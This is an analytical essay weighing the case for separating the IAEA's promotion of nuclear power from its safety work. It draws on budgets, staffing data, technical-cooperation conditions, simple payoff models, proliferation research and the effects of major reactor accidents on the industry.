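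Some of the agency's safety teams are small enough that sharing their experts matters. Staff account for 74% of the operational budget, at an average of about €142,000 each. At those rates, the €1.2 million for protecting nuclear installations against earthquakes, floods and other external hazards would pay for about six people. If the agency's promotional work also needs their advice, separating promotion from safety could force another organisation to hire specialists it would use only occasionally.

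In other fields, the IAEA already has separate teams. Its energy and safety departments both work on radioactive waste, decommissioning, ageing power plants and small modular reactors. The energy department's programme on fuel and waste receives €10.5 million, and the safety department's programme on waste and environmental safety receives €4.4 million. This duplication is not necessarily wasteful, because the teams approach these subjects differently. But it already exists, so defenders of the combined agency should not count it as a cost of separation.

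A new body would also need lawyers, accountants, computer systems and offices. The IAEA spends €94.6 million of its regular budget on policy, management and administration, although a safety body would need only a fraction of that. Organisations can share some of these costs without merging. The IAEA shares its headquarters complex with other organisations, and one of them, the UN Industrial Development Organization, manages the buildings for all of them.

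### Money that reaches safety through assistance

A split would also raise the question of who should control the assistance money that now pays for safety work. For 2026, the IAEA's programmes on installations, radiation and transport, waste, and emergencies have €30.4 million from the regular budget, and the agency expects another €34.1 million for them through technical cooperation. Much of this assistance is training, expert visits and equipment for recipient countries, so it cannot simply replace the budget for writing standards.

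If the IAEA kept all the assistance money, a new safety body would lose much of its practical work in developing countries. Governments could avoid this by moving the safety projects and their funding to the new body. But they would then have to agree how to divide a fund that developing countries regard as theirs, which may be harder than dividing the staff.

The IAEA spent €137.3 million on technical cooperation in 2024, according to its *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Health and nutrition took 30%, safety and security 15%, and energy 5%. A safety expert who works on technical cooperation is therefore not necessarily helping a government acquire reactors, and the programme as a whole is unlikely to be diverting safety experts to reactor promotion.

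The agency nevertheless faces political pressure to favour promotion. G-77 and China (2026), a statement by the main bloc of developing countries at the agency's budget committee, called for a balance between "promotional and non-promotional activities". The bloc asked the agency to put savings from staff costs into technical cooperation, and insisted that efficiency measures not harm promotional work. At the time, the draft budget for 2027 offered no increase, even for inflation, which the bloc counted as a cut of 3.8% a year.

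The safety and energy departments' regular allocations for 2026 are the same as in 2025, so the frozen budget has not so far moved money from safety to energy. But these totals are little guide to how safety staff spend their time, because staff could do more assistance and less standards work without changing the department's total. The agency could show whether this is happening by publishing the hours its safety specialists spend on standards, reviews and assistance, along with the requests they turn down.

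### How scarce the experts are

The IAEA seems to be short of money as well as specialists. In the two years to June 2025, it received an average of 142 applications for each advertised professional vacancy, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). On 1 June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were empty, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency attributed the rise to budget constraints that had delayed recruitment.

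These figures cover administrators as well as reactor engineers, and many applicants may have been unsuitable. The agency also runs targeted searches in fields where it has trouble recruiting. The IAEA's *Women in the Secretariat* (2025) counts 98 new professional staff in science and engineering over the two years, out of 210. Neither figure measures how many candidates could have led a reactor safety review. They do show that appealing to "scarce experts" is too vague, since the shortage will differ between specialities.

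A new safety body could start by taking over the IAEA's safety staff, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission. The two agencies would compete more for experts later, as staff left. The IAEA expects 360 of its 1,136 regular professional staff to retire or reach the end of their final contracts within seven years. This gives governments time to train replacements, but a split that seemed harmless at first could cause shortages several years later.

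### Whether promoters learn to give cautious advice

Experts who work for the same agency do not necessarily share what they know. Trevor Findlay spent more than two years studying the IAEA for *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012). In a summary published by the Belfer Center, he praises the agency as a "disinterested promoter" of nuclear energy because it is independent of the industry. But the summary also describes departments working in isolation and persistent internal barriers to sharing information. Carrigan's case for keeping closely related tasks together depends on staff coordinating them, so these barriers complicate the defense of the mixed mandate.

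The agency may have improved since 2012. In its current budget, it promises more cooperation between departments, and the safety department plans to work with others on small modular reactors and on making nuclear rules and designs more consistent. Staff could learn from such projects. It would be evidence of success if something they discovered while giving assistance led the agency to change a standard or ask a better question in a review.

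After a 2006 seminar that Hibbs attended, an East African delegate raised his estimate for a first reactor from ten years to thirty. This fits the claim that people who know how to build a nuclear programme also know how long it takes. His first estimate was too optimistic, since no East African country had a nuclear power plant ten years later.

But about two dozen countries took part, and we cannot conclude from one delegate's change of mind that the agency usually discourages bad plans. The others may have left with their plans unchanged, or more eager than before. We also do not know whether the delegate learned from an IAEA promoter, a safety specialist or another country's representative. Even a biased promoter has a reason to prefer a thirty-year programme to one that collapses after ten. A useful test would compare how all the delegations' timetables changed after the seminar with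 how timetables changed in countries that had taken advice elsewhere.

### Dalrymple's proposal to move the technical work

Will Dalrymple, then editor of Nuclear Engineering International, drew the opposite conclusion from the IAEA's record in an October 2012 editorial. He proposed that the agency keep politics, diplomacy and international development, where its slow search for consensus is useful, and leave technical and operational work to other organisations. He pointed out that the IAEA was nearly alone in its field when it was founded, but that governments could now choose among many official bodies, industry associations and technical support agencies.

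Dalrymple's main example was the IAEA's quite positive 2007 review of Japanese nuclear regulation. After Fukushima, two investigations blamed major problems in that regulation for the plant's inadequate protection. The IAEA had not missed the problem entirely, since its review asked Japan to clarify its regulators' roles. It is still a serious example, because pooling expertise does not help if reviewers are reluctant to say what they have found, and these reviewers had access to relevant experts but gave too favorable an overall verdict.

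Dalrymple worried about a conflict between diplomacy and technical judgement. An agency that needs governments to agree on treaties may hesitate to criticise them, even if it does nothing to promote nuclear power. A separate safety body would face some of the same pressure if it depended on governments for money and invitations. His proposal would separate promotion from safety, but the Japanese example does not show that promotion caused the weak review.

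He also left open which organisations should take over. The choice matters because an industry association would have closer ties to nuclear companies than the IAEA has. Dividing the work among several bodies could also break up the small teams where sharing experts is most valuable. His proposal is most persuasive for work that another organisation already does well, and weakest where the IAEA would have to rebuild its expertise elsewhere.

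### Sharing experts without sharing a mandate

The IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) jointly run a network of 89 radiation measurement laboratories in 76 countries, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's Activities related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2025). The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, calibrates the network's instruments and checks hospital radiation beams by post. This work helps hospitals offer cancer treatment and protects patients from wrong doses, and the two agencies did not have to merge to share it. However, calibration is unusually easy to share because both sides can specify exactly what they need, whereas it is much harder to write a contract that covers a reviewer's private doubts about a national regulator.

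Expert committees can bring specialists together for a few weeks a year without putting them under a promotional manager. They work well for writing standards, where members can study drafts at home, but less well for emergencies or long projects. Members also bring their employers' interests. Agneta Rising, for example, served for four years on the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA. She had also been a vice president at the Swedish power company Vattenfall, and she led the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, for more than seven years, according to World Nuclear News' *A sustainable future has diversity at its heart* (2020).

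Secondments would give a safety body more continuous help. A national regulator could lend it an engineer for two years and keep paying the salary. The IAEA has similar agreements with 16 member states to provide junior staff, and governments paid for 57 of these staff between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Those states include China, France, Russia, South Korea and the United States, all of which have companies that export reactors. A safety body that relied on free staff could therefore have no promotional mandate and still depend on countries with reactors to sell. It would need its own money to hire people from elsewhere.

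Consultants can also fill gaps. The IAEA had 280 on its regular budget in June 2025, and it has strengthened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts. A separate safety body could use some of the same people, as long as it knew who else was paying them and kept them out of reviews of their own advice.

Experts from different countries also cooperate on safety outside the IAEA, through the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). National regulators and researchers meet in its committees to compare their experience and organise joint research. But the agency also works on nuclear technology and economics, so it is not purely a safety body. Sama Bilbao y León, who headed its division for those subjects, left in 2020 to succeed Rising at the World Nuclear Association. Her career and Rising's show that experts can move between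 international agencies and the industry, whatever the agencies' mandates.

Networks of regulators avoid a formal promotional role more completely. Members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, for example, have agreed on common safety levels for existing reactors and committed to including them in their national rules. Findlay has encouraged regulators to set up their own international body, and plant operators already share safety experience through their own association. A network of regulators could supply reviewers and help write standards without employing every specialist full-time.

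A network for sharing experts would work best among countries that already have experienced regulators, who can lend staff, recognise poor advice and offer useful information in return. A government planning its first reactor may not be able to do any of this. It needs training, and someone to pay for it, before it can contribute much to the network.

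## Assistance as a reason to join and to accept safety rules

A government with little to offer a network of regulators still has a good reason to join the IAEA, because the agency will train its staff and send it equipment. Hibbs describes technical cooperation as the main reason the great majority of members belong. A country may join to get help with a cancer clinic or insect control. Its officials then attend the agency's meetings, use its standards and get to know its safety staff, and the government may eventually invite a peer review. Defenders of combining promotion with safety doubt that a body offering only rules would get countries this involved.

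The argument works only if assistance brings in states that would otherwise stay away, and those states become safer than they would have been outside the agency. The agency's history offers good evidence that assistance attracts members, but there is much less evidence that members run their reactors and hospitals more safely as a result.

### Roehrlich's thesis and its critics

Elisabeth Roehrlich makes the fullest case for the bargain in *Inspectors for Peace*. Roehrlich asks why the IAEA didn't fail, given that it spread nuclear technology while trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She argues that states needed tangible benefits to stay in the safeguards system. Promotion secured the agency's legitimacy and wide membership, made inspections look less like an imposition by the superpowers, and gave scientists and diplomats from hostile countries a shared task. Davenport (2022),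 in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, largely accepts this account and regards giving states access to the technology as necessary for controlling its use. She adds that readers who want a full history of the assistance itself may be disappointed.

Akira Kurosaki, one of the reviewers in Rentetzi and colleagues, points out that Roehrlich's book makes no comparison to establish how much assistance mattered to states when they decided to join and stay, or whether the IAEA would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to the technology. Roehrlich replies that this is mostly an academic question, because the Statute commits the agency to both sharing and control, and it had to balance them to keep almost every country as a member. Her reply explains why the agency's leaders could not simply drop promotion, but Kurosaki's question is a practical one for anyone designing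 a new agency, because they can write a different statute.

Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, doubts that the agency's survival counts as success. He describes it as dependent on the great powers and able to do little when a state breaks the rules. Roehrlich writes about how the agency kept its members' support, which an agency could do by asking very little of them. She does not claim to have measured how many weapons programmes it prevented.

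Roehrlich's evidence mostly concerns safeguards, so it supports only part of the argument about safety. Even for safeguards, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not IAEA membership, is what binds most states. The treaty requires inspections of non-members too, so more states are under safeguards than belong to the agency. An article in the agency's *Bulletin*, IAEA (2005), describes the treaty's system of rewards and benefits for countries that give up nuclear weapons. The promise of technology may therefore have helped persuade governments to sign, but a separate development agency could have kept that promise.

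States have been much slower to let the agency examine their safety. Membership let the agency offer reviews, but it did not make governments want them. Toshihiro Higuchi notes in Rentetzi and colleagues that after Chernobyl few members were willing to submit their nuclear power programmes to the agency's review, though many had belonged for decades. Roehrlich attributes this to the agency being only as strong as its members wanted it to be.

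### The money behind the bargain

Between 1970 and 1994, the assistance fund grew more slowly than the safeguards budget, despite the agreement to let the two grow together. According to Hibbs, annual spending on safeguards rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million over that period, while the assistance fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. The fund fell from roughly four times the safeguards budget to half of it, then recovered to about two-thirds of it by 2017.

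Some participants considered the agreement a cynical compromise, but it at least shows that developing countries could get something they wanted and make the richer members pay for it. The richer members kept one advantage, because compulsory contributions fund safeguards while the assistance fund relies on voluntary ones.

Donors still tend to pay for the work they value most. Kirsten and Zarka (2022), in *Balancing the Three Pillars of the NPT*, report that the European Union funded the agency's work on safety, security and safeguards but gave no budget support to technical cooperation. They urge the EU to fund it too, beginning with radiotherapy for cancer patients in developing countries, partly because frustration among states without nuclear weapons threatens the treaty. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a promise to those states, but it doesn't explain how a radiotherapy clinic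 would lead a government to regulate a reactor better.

### What recipients agree to

Recipients of assistance also take on safety duties, under the Statute and under a separate contract, the Revised Supplementary Agreement, which the Board has required them to sign since 1979. In it, the government promises to use the help only for peaceful purposes, to protect nuclear material and equipment, and to follow the agency's safety standards in the assisted work. Hibbs reports that a few states gave up future assistance on principle when the Board introduced this requirement. But the programme kept growing, so these conditions cannot have deterred many countries.

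Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* describes how a government applies for assistance. It submits a proposal with a timetable, the help it wants and its reasons for using nuclear technology. It must also explain whether it has the necessary safety and security arrangements. The agency's staff return the proposal with comments, often several times, before the Board makes the final decision. If the project uses nuclear material, the agency assesses whether the country's safety arrangements are adequate for it. Staff can therefore ask for improvements before they deliver anything, when the government has most reason to agree. Enforcement is looser than this procedure may suggest, since some countries have received assistance without signing a supplementary agreement.

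These duties cover only work that the agency assists. If the agency supplies a radiotherapy machine to a hospital, the hospital has to follow the agency's standards when using it. A hospital that buys the same machine from a manufacturer has no such obligation to the agency, although national law may set similar rules.

Companies and exporting governments supply power reactors, so the IAEA has little it could withdraw from a country that runs one badly. Exporters have more influence. Hibbs reports that Western governments whose companies sell reactors routinely urge new customers to host the agency's safety reviews. These governments could also urge customers to host reviews by a separate safety body.

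### When assistance changes a state's behaviour

Suppose assistance is worth 10 to a state. Following the safety rules would cost it 8, in salaries, equipment and delays, and would save it 3 by preventing accidents. The benefit to neighbouring countries may be much larger, but the government does not count it. Without assistance, joining and complying would leave the state 5 worse off, so it would not join.

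If the agency gives assistance only to states that comply, the state gains 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 and joins. If the agency gives the same assistance to everyone, the state still joins, so membership would look just as high, but the state does better by ignoring the rules, which gains it 10 instead of 5.

The agency could also spend its money on making compliance cheaper. Suppose its only assistance is training inspectors and providing measuring equipment, which cuts the state's cost of complying from 8 to 2. Complying now gives the state a net benefit of 3 − 2 = 1, so it has a small reason of its own to follow the rules.

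| What the agency offers | Payoff if the state complies | Payoff if it joins but ignores the rules | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | −5 | 0 | Stays out |
| Assistance only for states that comply | 5 | 0 | Joins and complies |
| Assistance for every member | 5 | 10 | Joins and ignores the rules |
| Safety help that cuts the cost to 2 | 1 | 0 | Joins and complies |

In practice, a state may not believe that the agency will cut it off. Let A be the value of assistance, c the cost of compliance, b its safety benefit to the state, and q the chance that the agency notices a violation and withholds the assistance. The state complies if

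A + b − c ≥ (1 − q)·A, which simplifies to q·A ≥ c − b.

With the original numbers, q must be at least 0.5, but if the assistance is worth only 6, q must be at least 0.83. A small programme therefore needs a very credible threat, and the IAEA's programme is small. Getmansky finds that the median country received about $347,000 a year for national projects from 2004 to 2012, in 2009 dollars. That might persuade a health ministry to keep a register of its radiation sources, but it is unlikely to persuade a government to delay a reactor on which it is spending billions.

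The numbers in the example are invented. States also respond to habit, professional pride and pressure from their neighbours, and an engineer who has trained with the agency may follow its standards without any threat. But defenders who rely on this kind of influence need evidence that training changed what people did after they went home, and membership numbers don't provide it.

### The Model Project on radiation protection

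In 1994 the IAEA began the Model Project on radiation protection infrastructure, which combined safety duties with help in meeting them. It dealt with radiation sources in hospitals, factories and laboratories. These sources can kill when nobody keeps track of them. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died from exposure to the caesium inside. The agency had been sending advisory teams to developing countries since 1984. The teams found that many governments had no working radiation regulator, and advice alone had not fixed this.

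The project started with about 50 countries and later included more than 80. Each country worked toward five milestones based on international safety standards. To reach the first, it had to pass a radiation protection law, set up a regulator, list its radiation sources, and start licensing and inspecting the people who used them. The other four covered protecting workers, patients and the public, and preparing for emergencies. The agency agreed on an action plan with each government and supplied training, expert advice, equipment and help drafting laws.

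Most participating countries passed laws and named a regulator, and many compiled a list of their sources, but progress was slower than the agency had planned. Parliaments took years to pass legislation. Countries found it harder to make the new system work, and some regulators lacked the staff or independence to inspect hospitals and companies. In 2002 the agency still thought that more than 100 countries might lack the minimum controls. It was particularly worried about some 50 countries that were not members, because they could not receive its assistance.

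The Model Project is the defenders' strongest example. It reached many countries that would have struggled to build a regulator alone, and it called for changes to their institutions as well as training courses. The concern about non-members also fits the claim that membership helps. But the project had no comparison group, and laws and lists are easier to count than any accidents avoided. Countries that stayed outside the agency were also often smaller or poorer, which would have weakened their regulators anyway.

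The project provided help with safety. A body with no promotional mandate could have trained the same inspectors if it had the money and health ministries wanted to deal with it. With its mixed mandate, the agency could also offer more equipment and projects to countries that improved their controls. This probably helped officials who had to persuade a finance ministry to pay for a regulator. How much it helped depends partly on whether governments thought the agency might refuse them equipment and projects if their controls did not improve.

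### Whether the agency would withhold assistance

Officials who run an assistance programme have reasons to keep projects going. A completed project pleases the recipient, the donor and the managers who report how much of the budget they have used. If an official stops a project because a country's regulator is too weak, the recipient complains and the money may go unspent.

Countries that want the agency's help rarely go without it. The share of members receiving assistance rose from 20% in 1980 to nearly 100% in 1990, according to Hibbs, as states insisted on their equal right to the benefits of membership. In the later period that Getmansky studied, about 80% received some assistance each year, and most of the others were rich countries, which usually do not apply. Nearly universal assistance makes a threat to exclude a country harder to believe. It does not prove that the agency ignored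 safety, because staff may have fixed weak proposals during the rounds of comments.

Safeguards are not a strict condition for assistance either. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) lists technical cooperation for countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1997 and 2007, and assistance in 2007 to states without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. If the agency's members did not make assistance depend on the checks they care about most, they seem unlikely to make it depend on voluntary safety standards.

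Assistance can still work as a reward. Getmansky found that accepting the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites, made assistance more likely for states whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States, and sometimes increased the amount. It had no such effect for states that shared American preferences, which would probably have cooperated anyway. This is consistent with the agency and its main donors using assistance to win over reluctant governments.

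Getmansky acknowledges that the data show which countries received assistance, but not whether the others were turned down or never applied. A government that accepts tougher inspections may also become more interested in applying. Serving on the Board also raised the chances of assistance for the same group of states, so a reluctant country could get assistance through political influence as well as better behaviour. Nobody has run a comparable test for safety, such as checking whether countries that host peer reviews and act on them receive more assistance afterwards.

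In its best-known refusal, in 2006, the agency turned down Iran's request for help with the safety of its research reactor at Arak because of concerns about weapons proliferation. The refusal may have been right, but it did not make the reactor safer. An agency that wants to use assistance to improve safety therefore has to choose carefully what it withholds. Delaying new equipment puts pressure on a government without increasing the danger, but cancelling training for its inspectors could leave people less protected.

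An agency could make its threat to withhold assistance more believable by taking the decision away from the officials who deliver projects. It could require its safety department's approval for each project and publish the reasons for any refusal, though the head of the agency might still press the department to approve a popular project. Alternatively, a development agency could require a certificate from a separate safety body before sending equipment. Assistance would then still depend on safety even if separate agencies handled the two, as long as the development agency respected the certificate and governments did not turn to a less demanding supplier. The IAEA has the advantage that a single Board can impose the condition on the whole programme, but the Board has used this power sparingly over several decades.

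### Assistance that feeds the danger

Bringing a country into an agency may do more harm than good if the assistance helps it do something dangerous. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that looks innocent, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. People and skills can move from a civilian programme to a military one, so assistance makes a bomb cheaper to build.

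Fuhrmann's agreements are between governments and can involve far more technology than an IAEA project. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, therefore examined the agency's own technical cooperation projects from 1972 onward. They found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the work of producing and processing reactor fuel. Two steps in that work, enriching uranium and separating plutonium, can also supply material for a bomb. The finding challenges the agency's defenders because it suggests that some of the help that draws states into the safeguards system also adds to the proliferation risks that inspectors must watch for.

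The finding does not apply to all of the agency's work. Most technical cooperation has no connection with the fuel cycle, and help for farmers or cancer patients contributes very little to a weapons programme. Getmansky also found that fuel-cycle assistance tends to go to relatively well-off members. Those countries are better able to build weapons even without the agency's help, so a comparison that did not fully account for their wealth and industry would exaggerate the effect of assistance. A government that secretly wants a bomb may also apply for fuel-cycle help for that reason, in which case the assistance is partly a result of its plans.

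According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started to pursue nuclear weapons. Only five countries had an energy programme before they pursued weapons, and of these only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Scholars still dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes but never pursued weapons.

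Miller then used data from 1954 to 2000 to compare the annual chance that countries with and without an operating power reactor would start a weapons programme. It was 0.17% with a reactor and 0.25% without. When he also counted countries building their first reactor as having an energy programme, the order reversed, to 0.51% for countries with an energy programme and 0.20% for the rest. Only about 15 weapons programmes began in this period, four of them in countries with a reactor in operation or under construction, so one or two different decisions could have changed the comparison considerably.

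He also ran nine statistical models, some of which accounted for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. In seven, countries with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any model. With so few cases, he could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

His explanation is that a civilian programme brings political restraints along with technical skill. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. They also leave a country dependent on imported fuel and parts, so it has more to lose from sanctions. The United States used this dependence in 1978, when it made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities. Other major suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. This is a stronger form of the defenders' bargain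 than the IAEA usually offers, because customers needed the exports and suppliers could stop them.

Miller's results do not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Miller studied power reactors, not assistance. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a plant. They could have gained useful knowledge while avoiding much of the scrutiny and dependence that come with a working reactor. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Correspondence*.

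Hymans (2011) disputes the assumption that nuclear assistance always builds technical capacity. He argues that civilian cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to make weapons. Foreign contacts give scientists more power to follow their own interests or leave for better jobs abroad, and a government that manages its scientists badly may lose the ones it most needs. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito. The same process would also harm safety, because a country can lose reactor inspectors this way as easily as weapons designers.

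Assistance that makes each reactor safer can still increase the total danger if it leads countries to build more of them. If training halves the chance of a serious accident at each reactor, but advice and encouragement lead a region to build three times as many, the expected number of serious accidents rises by half. Nobody has measured this effect for the IAEA, and in most countries its encouragement probably matters much less than the price of electricity or a generous loan from an exporter. The agency can reduce the risk by helping a country build a competent regulator before helping with the reactor, but some governments will then wait years for the assistance they joined to get.

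## Safety as a condition of the industry's growth

An agency that encourages countries to build reactors has a lot to lose from an accident at any of them. After an accident, lenders may charge more interest on new plants, and regulators may order expensive changes to old ones. Defenders of the mixed mandate therefore expect a sincere promoter to want safety even at plants whose owners would rather save the money. People were already making this argument five months after Chernobyl. According to the record of the IAEA's General Conference in September 1986, one speaker described safety as "of the greatest value to the development of nuclear power".

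### A loss that every plant shares

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 400 reactors, each with a different owner. A safety measure costs €5 million per plant and lowers the chance of a serious accident there by 0.2 percentage points over the plant's remaining life. An accident would cost the owner €1,000 million. It would also cost each of the other plants €10 million in inspections, forced changes and lost business.

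The owner expects the measure to save 0.002 × €1,000 million, or €2 million, and so declines to pay €5 million for it. But an accident would also cost the other 399 plants a total of €3,990 million. The expected saving for the industry is therefore 0.002 × €4,990 million, or about €10 million, so a body that cares about the whole industry would want the owner to install the measure.

In general, let d be the reduction in the chance of an accident, L the owner's loss, e the loss to each other plant, N the number of plants and c the cost of the measure. The owner acts if d·L > c. The industry body acts if

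d·(L + (N − 1)·e) > c.

If all 400 owners install the measure, each pays €5 million and saves about €10 million, of which €8 million comes from the other owners' precautions. An owner would do better by not installing it while the others did, since he would still save the €8 million and pay nothing. The owners therefore need an organisation that can enforce an agreement to install it.

The calculation leaves out harm to people who live near the plants. Suppose an accident also does €20,000 million of harm to the public, and the industry pays for none of it.

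| Who decides | Accident losses they count | Expected saving | If the measure costs €5 million | If it costs €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's owner | €1,000 million | €2 million | Declines | Declines |
| A body for the whole industry | €4,990 million | About €10 million | Installs | Declines |
| A government that counts public harm | €24,990 million | About €50 million | Installs | Installs |

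A promoter that serves the industry's interests is therefore more careful than a single owner but less careful than the public would like. Its interest in safety also depends on how much an accident costs other plants and how many plants it affects. The industry body would no longer want the €5 million measure if an accident cost each other plant less than about €3.8 million, or if it cost them the full €10 million each but affected only plants in one country with 100 reactors.

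### What three accidents did to reactor construction

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt the nuclear industry mainly in the United States. In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, Csereklyei (2014) compared construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found a lasting fall in the United States after the accident, but no worldwide fall. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a set of slides, the former industry executive Wallace (2011) counts 100 cancelled American plants and no new licence for 32 years. The accident was not the only cause of the cancellations. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it, when new plants were already struggling to compete on cost.

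Chernobyl fits the defenders' argument much better. Csereklyei found that it reduced construction starts worldwide, although the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, according to survey data in Makarin, Qian and Wang's *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024). They also studied 34 countries that have had nuclear plants and found that each added, on average, 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after 1986. The fall was larger in the 15 democracies, at 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year.

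Makarin and colleagues counted reactors in operation, though, and a reactor takes many years to build. Part of the slowdown they date to 1986 must reflect orders that utilities did not place in the 1970s. Csereklyei used data on construction starts, which avoids most of this problem. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as only one factor in the industry's decline.

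Rival industries can increase the loss that one accident causes across an industry. Makarin and colleagues found no link before Chernobyl between donations from fossil fuel companies and fewer pro-nuclear votes in the US Congress. After the accident, members who had received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. A promoter cannot control how its competitors will use an accident, which gives it another reason to prevent accidents but also another reason to play them down.

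Makarin and colleagues found that as new construction slowed, utilities in democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates to meet demand, and that older reactors had more accidents. If fear of accidents stops new construction without closing old plants, the reactors still running may become more dangerous on average.

Fukushima's effects were more uneven. Within about three months of the accident, Germany, Italy and Switzerland had decided to give up nuclear power, AFP reported in *No 'business as usual' as IAEA meets on nuclear safety* (2011). But Blandford and May observed in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that the worldwide trend toward expansion continued and that many developing countries planned to build quickly.

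By 2025 the world had more than 400 operating reactors and over 60 under construction, according to *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (Lederer, 2026). The International Energy Agency raised its forecast for nuclear power again in November 2026. *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (World Nuclear News, 2026) attributes the change mainly to the war in the Middle East, which disrupted energy supplies. Governments that badly want electricity will evidently build reactors despite the memory of Fukushima, so safety is only one influence on growth and at times a fairly weak one.

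A larger industry would nevertheless have more to lose. In the IAEA's high projection, small modular reactors alone could supply 284 gigawatts by 2060. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, converts this to 946 units of 300 megawatts. If an accident at one reactor would damage confidence in the rest, their makers and the IAEA would have good reason to worry about the least safe operator.

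### The IAEA's safety work after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl quickly led to new international law. The Soviet government had waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident. In September 1986 the IAEA's members adopted two conventions on responding to nuclear accidents rather than preventing them. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that might affect them, and the other sets out how states can ask for and provide emergency help.

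The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with prevention, was not adopted until 1994. It obliges states to report on the safety of their plants and face questions from other parties at regular meetings, but it sets no penalties for poor performance. Roehrlich, in her reply in Rentetzi and colleagues, argues that major accidents drove change and that Chernobyl persuaded states to give the agency a new role in safety. Higuchi thinks the accident hardly changed that role, citing states' reluctance to accept reviews. They are partly talking about different things, since the agency formally acquired new duties but governments remained free to ignore much of its advice.

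Safety spending also rose. Before the accident, the agency's 1986 budget set aside $5.0 million for nuclear safety and radiation protection, compared with $8.1 million for nuclear power and the fuel cycle and $33.3 million for safeguards, according to figures a minister gave the UK Parliament. In September the agency sent the General Conference an expanded safety programme, based partly on recommendations from experts who had met to analyse the accident (IAEA 1986). According to a UK government note from later that year, Morris Rosen, the agency's head of nuclear safety, expected a request for $2 million more and about 15 new professional posts. The note gives the existing safety budget as $6 million, so the increase would have been about a third.

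The increase did not lead to a long expansion. *IAEA General Conference deals with nuclear safety, environmental issues* reports that safety was still one of the main concerns at the 1989 General Conference, but members approved a total budget for 1990 with no growth after inflation.

Governments were similarly slow to pay after Fukushima. The IAEA's *Chairpersons' Summaries* (2011), from a ministerial conference that June, called for a significant increase in the safety budget and acknowledged that some members did not apply the agency's standards at all. In September the General Conference endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that relied on voluntary steps, after proposals for compulsory reviews had failed. WISE International, an antinuclear campaign group, notes that the agency's 2012 budget grew by 2.1% before price adjustments, less than the 2.8% the Director General had first proposed.

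That budget contained no money for the Action Plan, according to a December 2011 Bloomberg report reposted in *Books translated by Mari Takenouchi* (Takenouchi, 2013). The report puts spending on preventing accidents at 8.9% of that year's €352 million regular budget, or about €31 million. The €42.8 million for safety and security in 2026 may not cover exactly the same work, but prices in the euro area have risen by roughly a third since 2011, which would account for most of the difference.

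Emergency work can also use up money meant for prevention. Findlay reports that the agency moved about 200 people from their normal jobs to the Fukushima response. The response used all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget and required a one-off transfer from other programmes.

In both cases the agency's staff asked for more money for safety, as defenders of the mixed mandate would expect if a promoter fears another accident. Member states decided how much to provide, and they would also decide how much to give a separate safety body, so the small increases are poor evidence against the mixed mandate. But the small increases do weaken the claim that a shared interest in avoiding accidents will lead governments to pay for prevention.

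### Industry bodies built on shared risk

American utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy INPO and described how it worked. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review.

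INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president showed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why immediately. A 5 meant the plant should shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

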